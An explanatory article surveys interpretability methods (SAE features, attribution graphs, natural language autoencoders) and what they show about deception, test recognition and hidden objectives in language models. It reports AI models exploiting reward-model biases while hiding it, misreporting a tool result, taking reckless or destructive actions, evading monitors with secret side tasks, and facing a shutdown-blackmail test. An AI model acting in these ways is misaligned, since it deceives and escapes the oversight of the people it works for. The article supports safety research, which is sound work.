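In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained new models in which most weights are zero, so that each unit has few connections. They then looked for the smallest circuit that could perform each of several simple tasks. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact severely reduced performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

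Turner and colleagues report that sparser weights make a model easier to interpret but less capable, although this trade-off improves as models get larger. They also cite a replication by Drori in which small, readable circuits did not always match what the model computes. This can happen because the search selects for any small circuit that does the task, whether or not the full model does it that way.

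Sparse training also lets researchers explain a new model, whereas safety questions usually concern an existing one. The OpenAI researchers trained some sparse models alongside an existing ordinary model, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations at each layer. The training aims for any mixture of sparse and ordinary layers to predict text well. Researchers could then study a circuit in the sparse model and transfer a change to the ordinary one, but they would still have to check that both models use the same mechanism.

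Cross-layer transcoders work on existing models far larger than any that parameter decomposition has handled. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 would take about 210 hours on one H100, a high-end Nvidia chip. They estimate about 3,800 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version, with 5 million features and more training data. Researchers need to train the transcoder only once for each model, and in May 2025 Anthropic released an open-source library for drawing graphs of open models. Labelling and grouping the features still takes considerable time for every new prompt.

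## What can a map of features show about safety?

Safety researchers would like to be able to say that a model will never lie or manipulate its users. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) describes claims like these as the long-term goal of research on features. Ordinary tests can't establish them, because a test measures a model's average behavior on a sample of inputs, while the claims cover every possible input, including ones unlike anything in the sample.

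Nobody can check every possible input to a model, but researchers might one day be able to check all of its features. Olah suggests that if the set of features were complete, checking it would in some sense cover everything the model does. *Critiques of Interpretability* uses the term enumerative safety for this strategy of analysing every feature in a model to find the dangerous ones. Olah described the idea as vague and highly speculative, with "a significant chance of not working".

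Any capable model probably has several features for deception, since without any it could hardly follow the plot of a spy novel or warn a user about a scam. It would therefore be a mistake to look for a list with no bad features on it. Safety depends on what those features do, for example whether any of them affects how the model reports on its own work. To establish that, researchers need to study circuits as well as features. *Critiques of Interpretability* similarly objects that risk often comes from high-level behaviours, and that a search for risky components can miss broader capabilities.

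Features can also support weaker claims, long before anyone has a complete list. The table orders some claims about deception from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model has a feature for deception | Texts that activate the feature |
| The feature is active in this conversation | Its activation, and a check of what it responds to at that strength |
| The feature drives what the model does here | An experiment that changes the feature in this conversation |
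| No such feature is active, so the model is not deceiving anyone | Proof that the known features cover every way the model could deceive |
| The same holds for inputs that nobody has tested | Proof that the features keep their meanings and connections on those inputs |

### The model has a feature for deception

The dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues built for Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024 included features for manipulation, treacherous turns, and hiding one's strength while biding one's time. The last of these responded to stories about people who kept quiet for years before taking revenge. Another feature, for backdoors in software, also responded to pictures of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a USB drive inside.

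"Scaling Monosemanticity" treats the presence of features for deception and flattery as unsurprising, since the model had presumably read countless stories about betrayal, flattery and killer robots. The paper distinguishes between knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying. A deception feature is evidence only that a model knows about lies, so the paper says that finding one should not change anyone's view of how dangerous the model is. It considers the interesting result to be that researchers could find such features in a large model and intervene on them. It also says that the work did not show that any feature was useful for safety.

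In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) catalogued 1,758 safety-related features in a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The features relate to pornography, politics, violence and terror. To find them, the researchers started with queries about sensitive subjects and had a language model rewrite each one to remove the sensitive concept while changing as little else as possible. They selected features that responded mainly to the original queries, and a reasoning model described each feature. They also trained the SAEs on text about these subjects, which should help with concepts that are rare in other text.

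The number of safety-related features the researchers found depends heavily on how they set up the SAE. The table shows the counts for SAEs on the same MLP layer, each with 20,480 features in total.

| Active features per token | Safety-related features |
|---|---|
| 20 | 366 |
| 200 | 1,160 |
| 500 | 775 |
| 1,000 | 264 |
| 2,000 | 0 |

The model is the same in every row, so we can infer little from a figure like 1,758 about how many dangerous concepts the model represents. The descriptions are also fairly weak. Activations predicted from them had an average correlation of 0.33 with the real ones, even with the best of three describing models. Weng and colleagues treat a feature as interpretable if this correlation is above 0.2, and about 80% of features passed. But at a correlation of 0.2, the prediction accounts for only 4% of the variation in the activations. The catalogue could help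 a researcher find features to study, but someone building a monitor would have to test each label first.

### The feature is active in this conversation

An active feature is easy to over-interpret, because it shows that the model represents a topic but doesn't reveal the model's goals. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet questions about itself, such as "What is it like to be you?", and looked for features that were not active when they asked about the weather. They found features for ghosts and souls, for being trapped, for saying "I'm fine" insincerely, and for artificial intelligence that escapes human control and threatens humanity. A model could use that last feature even to explain that its developers trained it to be harmless.

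Active features are more informative when they suggest a question that researchers had not thought to ask. In one test, the user told the model to forget a word, and the model falsely claimed to have done so. A transformer can't delete a word from a conversation. Just before the answer, a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active. Templeton and colleagues say that they might not have predicted that this feature would be active.

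A linear probe can only detect concepts its designers had in mind, because they need labelled examples to train it. Templeton and colleagues built crude probes from the same few prompts they had used to find features, subtracting the activations for prompts without the concept from those for prompts with it. They could not interpret any of the resulting directions from the texts that activated them, and in most cases steering with these directions did not have the expected effect.

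This comparison favours features, because a handful of examples gives a probe very little to train on. Researchers who want to detect a known danger, such as requests for help with weapons, can usually collect many more. The probe then probably does better, as trained classifiers usually did when Shone and Dunlap compared them with individual neurons. The same reasoning applies to SAE features. Training optimises a probe for one question, whereas an SAE divides up everything in the activations and may split the relevant concept among many features. But researchers only need to train an SAE once, and can then search it for any number of concepts.

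### Reading activations as text

SAEs and attribution graphs both produce output that takes expert work to interpret (Anthropic, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026). In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this problem by replacing the SAE's dictionary of features with ordinary language.

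A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser *V*, receives a single activation vector in place of a word and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor *R*, sees only this text and tries to rebuild the vector. The researchers train both to minimise the average of

‖**x** − *R*(*V*(**x**))‖²

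where **x** is the original activation. This is the reconstruction error of an SAE with a text in the middle instead of a list of feature strengths. The trained NLAs explain 60% to 80% of the variance. They can also describe a concept that is too rare or too specific to have its own entry in a dictionary.

This formula doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. In some early runs the text turned into gibberish while the reconstruction kept improving. The researchers prevented this by first training the verbaliser to imitate summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and by penalising it for drifting too far from its starting point. They also checked whether the two models were passing information in a hidden code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, translating them into French or reordering the paragraphs made the reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to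 be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The descriptions contain many false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description included a specific source that does not appear in the passage. Statements were more often right when they concerned the general theme rather than details, and when they recurred across neighbouring tokens rather than appearing once. Researchers can check these statements against the original text, but they have no such record for checking statements about what the model was thinking, which are the ones that matter for safety.

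### Does the model recognise a test?

Anthropic used NLAs in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and also tried SAE features, attribution graphs and activation oracles (models that answer questions about activations). One aim was to find out whether Opus 4.6 recognises safety tests without saying so. If it does, its good behaviour in those tests may not carry over to real use.

In the scenario where an AI assistant could use an affair to blackmail the person shutting it down, Claude Opus 4.6 chose not to, and it never mentioned that the scenario might be a test. But the NLA's description of one activation included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

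To measure this more systematically, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and used the NLA to describe the activation at each. A grading model then flagged the transcript if any of the 50 descriptions referred to an evaluation. This method flagged more than 5% of transcripts on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model's output never mentioned a test. It also flagged two of 50 real coding sessions (4%), both conversations about designing evaluations. A rate just above 5% is therefore weak evidence, because it is so close to the rate in ordinary use.

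Nobody can directly observe whether the model took a scenario for a test, so the researchers checked the score by changing things that should affect it. For example, they rewrote a chemistry exam question as a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab. Across eleven evaluations, the more realistic versions never produced a higher score than the originals, although several differences were too small to mean much. Steering the model towards or away from representing the scenario as a test also moved the score in the expected direction.

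These checks support using the score to compare evaluations, but not treating it as a probability. The score can also miss a lot. On the blackmail test, the model mentioned being tested more often than the NLA detected it. If only 1% of a response's tokens carry the relevant information, a random sample of 50 tokens will include at least one of them about 40% of the time.

### The feature drives what the model does

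Steering gives the most dramatic evidence that features affect behaviour. When Templeton and colleagues held a feature for secrecy at five times its maximum activation, Claude 3 Sonnet planned in its private notes to lie to the user. With a feature for scam emails at ten times its maximum, it wrote a scam that it would normally refuse to. These experiments show that the model can lie and write scams, but not that it does either without steering.

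In the "forget" example, someone could easily misread the conflict feature as part of the lie, because it was active just before the model gave a false answer. When the researchers raised the feature to twice its maximum, the model instead told the truth, repeating the word and explaining that it could not forget. Raising a feature for openness and honesty had the same effect.

A feature for harm can also help the model behave well. In one example, a user asked how to make methamphetamine and the model refused. The researchers estimated how much each active feature contributed to the word "cannot" in the refusal, and the largest contribution came from a feature that responds to drugs, credit-card theft, violence and abuse. This estimate is better evidence about normal behaviour than the steering experiments, because the feature was active at its natural strength.

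The label alone would not have shown any of this, just as labels did not show which of Anthropic's "desperation" features could lead to blackmail. A monitor that flagged every activation of the harm feature would flag many refusals.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested a more specific causal claim by editing the text of NLA descriptions. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with a system prompt indicating that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the reward appeared in the NLA descriptions. They changed "reward" to "penalty" there, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation at a single token of the system prompt.

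The model gave odd numbers much more often than it did after a random change of the same kind, and it still always answered with numbers. Since the edit concerned the reward and did not specify which number to choose, this is good evidence that the model's representation of the reward influenced its choice. But the setup is fragile. Small changes to the prompt altered how often the model gave even numbers, and the researchers could not reproduce the behaviour through Anthropic's public interface.

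### Was it lying about the tool?

One case from the same audit bears more directly on whether a model is lying. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and told it to use a calculation tool, which they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. Judging from the transcript alone, the model could have deliberately misreported the tool's output.

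The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then relied on that answer. They mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave the wrong report. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. An attribution graph supported the idea that the model relied on its earlier answer. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, and they influenced the answer more than the feature for the tool's result did.

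This is probably the best use of features among these examples. Two methods with different weaknesses found the same mechanism, and that mechanism distinguishes between explanations that a reader of the transcript could not tell apart. The graph does not settle whether a model has been dishonest if it registers a discrepancy but leaves it out of its output.

Similar evidence now appears in Anthropic's reports on new models. *White-Box Interpretability*, an unofficial summary of the company's work on Claude Mythos Preview, lists SAE features for "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and guilt over wrongdoing. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. According to the company's interpretability analyses, the model is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. This makes an innocent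 misunderstanding less likely, but it doesn't follow that the awareness causes the actions. It might even restrain them, as the harm feature did for the methamphetamine request.

### No deception feature is active

An inactive feature provides much less information than an active one. Suppose that 10% of conversations involve deception, and that a detector catches 60% of these, with false alarms on 4% of the rest. An alarm raises the probability of deception from 10% to about 63%. If there is no alarm, the probability falls only to 4.4%. To bring it below 0.1%, the detector would have to catch more than 99% of deceptive conversations. Researchers also cannot measure what share a detector catches for kinds of deception they have never seen.

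An audit of a model with a hidden objective shows that an SAE can miss what the auditor is looking for. Marks and colleagues designed the exercise in 2025, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated it with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. The test model's developers first trained it on documents about an invented academic paper, which described 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. According to the paper, reward models score recipes higher if they contain chocolate, for example, and score answers lower if they advise seeing a doctor. Further training then taught the test model to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

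The auditor was an AI agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, that could question the model and inspect its activations. To succeed, the auditor had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting errors in reward models. Listing the model's strange habits, such as adding chocolate to an omelette, was not enough.

In earlier work on the same exercise, agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the invented documents and failed with one not trained on them. This suggested that the SAE might mostly be a complicated way to search the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained both their SAE and their NLA on general text only. Their SAE did not reliably help the agents, whether or not they could also search the model's training data. It had features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias that connected them.

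Agents with the NLA could find the hidden objective without access to the training data. The NLA described the model's habits as known reward-model biases, and some of its descriptions mentioned the Oxford study. The NLA also improved results when agents could search all of the training data, but not when they could search only the data from the first stage, where a search for "reward model" led almost immediately to the invented documents.

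The result is encouraging, but the auditors had help they would not have with an unfamiliar model. They placed the NLA just before the middle of the network, where earlier researchers had found a feature for reward-model bias. Descriptions from another NLA, two-thirds of the way through, often mentioned specific biases but never the concept behind them. Someone who chose the later layer could have concluded there was no hidden objective. The agents also knew they were looking for the cause of a model's misalignment, so the exercise doesn't show what they would report about an aligned model.

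Even a much better NLA might miss some dangers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a model may be unable to put certain information into words, such as the trigger for a backdoor, although other methods can detect it in the activations. The verbaliser starts as a copy of the model, so it could have the same limitation.

### Finding a problem or ruling one out

Partial coverage is often enough to find a problem. Suppose a model deceives its users in ten different ways, and a dictionary has an independent 30% chance of containing a useful feature for each. The chance of detecting at least one is 97%, but the chance of detecting all ten is about 6 in a million. If the model has only one way of deceiving users, the chance of detecting it is 30%, and an auditor who finds nothing has learned very little.

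This difference explains how researchers can get practical value from methods that fall far short of enumerative safety. For example, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. NLA descriptions showed that the model represented the user as a native speaker of that language well before it switched, and often before anything in the prompt plausibly suggested this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guessed that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, then searched the training data and found such examples. They needed only one correct clue to do this, regardless of how many other features they had missed.

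Nobody is close to finding enough features to rule out a problem. Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding all the features, even in the one layer they studied. They expected that finding all the features in every layer with 2024 methods would take much more computing power than training the model, and said the field would need far more efficient algorithms. The rarest concepts would also be the last to appear, and even a complete list would not show how the features act together.

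### Inputs that nobody has tested

Suppose a model is given 10,000 randomly chosen tests and passes them all. The usual 95% upper limit on its failure rate is 3 divided by the number of tests, or 3 in 10,000. Over 100 million conversations, a failure rate of 3 in 10,000 would allow 30,000 failures. The calculation assumes the tests resemble the conversations, which may not be true if the model can recognise tests.

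Templeton and colleagues hope that interpretability can become a kind of "test set for safety", which would show whether a model that seems safe in training will also be safe in use. For that to work, conclusions about features have to hold on inputs unlike those researchers used to find the features. One such conclusion, in their example, would be that suppressing certain features provides high assurance that a model will not help anyone make a biological or chemical weapon.

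*Scaling Monosemanticity* reports two encouraging signs that features generalise beyond the data used to find them. Features learned from text, like the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, also respond to images. Some features respond both to discussions of a subject and to actual instances of it, as the feature for security vulnerabilities does with vulnerable code. An SAE trained on abstract discussions of deception might therefore learn features that also respond to real examples.

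Both results involve familiar concepts in a new form, so they provide little evidence about concepts missing from the dictionary. The attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku also include a counterexample, in which a request in scrambled spelling produced almost only error nodes. People who try to get around a model's safeguards look for unusual inputs of this kind, so good results on ordinary text may not hold in the cases that matter most.

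The approach has not yet replaced behavioural evidence in decisions about new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has more than 200 pages, of which about four cover analyses of the model's internals, in a part on the reliability of the alignment assessment. The main findings in its summary come from behavioural tests and monitoring the model in use.

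Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It said it had become more uncertain after incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations. The models' developers had not anticipated the situations in which this happened, and a reliable test set for safety would have given some warning beforehand.

Findings in the same report are a reason to look inside models more closely. Claude Mythos 5.1 was among the best models Anthropic has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing secret side tasks without detection. Anthropic considers this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. A monitor that reads activations does not depend on what the model writes. However, models may adapt to such monitors too, especially if developers use the monitors' readings in training.

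### Starting from the parts or from the question

Olah argues that top-down searches, which look for something like deception in a model without first working out what all its parts do, can easily mislead researchers. He gives the example of a probe trained to detect dog heads at some layer of an image model. The probe may work very well even if that layer only has separate detectors for snouts, fur and eyes, because together these predict a dog's head. A researcher would then wrongly conclude that the network already represents dog heads at that layer.

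A probe for deception could go wrong in the same way. It might respond to tense dialogue or talk of secrets, and miss a calm lie about a calculation. Olah proposes understanding features and circuits first, then using them as a foundation for checking larger claims. Olah also hopes that features fall into organised families, so that nobody has to study millions of them one at a time.

Smith, in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, doubts that this foundation can support enumerative safety, since a network may do things that no catalogue of separately meaningful features would describe. NLAs raise a more practical challenge. They outperformed an SAE in the hidden-objective audit, even though they don't show which parts of a network do what. But an NLA's verbaliser is a whole language model, so it could infer something plausible that the activation does not contain, which is the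 weakness Olah warns about. An SAE's encoder applies only a simple formula, which leaves much less room for this kind of error.

Simpler methods also suit some purposes better because they need less compute. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would produce about 5 million tokens of text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider longer transcripts impractical and rule out using an NLA to read every token during a large training run. SAEs and probes use little enough compute that they might be able to run all the time. An auditor could use them to pick out suspicious passages, apply an NLA to those passages, and test its explanation with an experiment on the model.

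AI systems already do much of this work. In the hidden-objective audit, one Claude model investigated another, a third graded the reports, and the NLA began as a copy of the model under investigation. Olah warned in 2023 that if people rely on AI to audit AI, they have to ask whether to trust the auditor, and the failures of different safety methods could become correlated. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think a verbaliser might report honestly even when the original model would not, because its training rewards it for describing the activation fully. They had people check samples of the grading, including 22 of the audit reports. To test the auditor's honesty as well, researchers would need a model that tries to hide something from its own copy.
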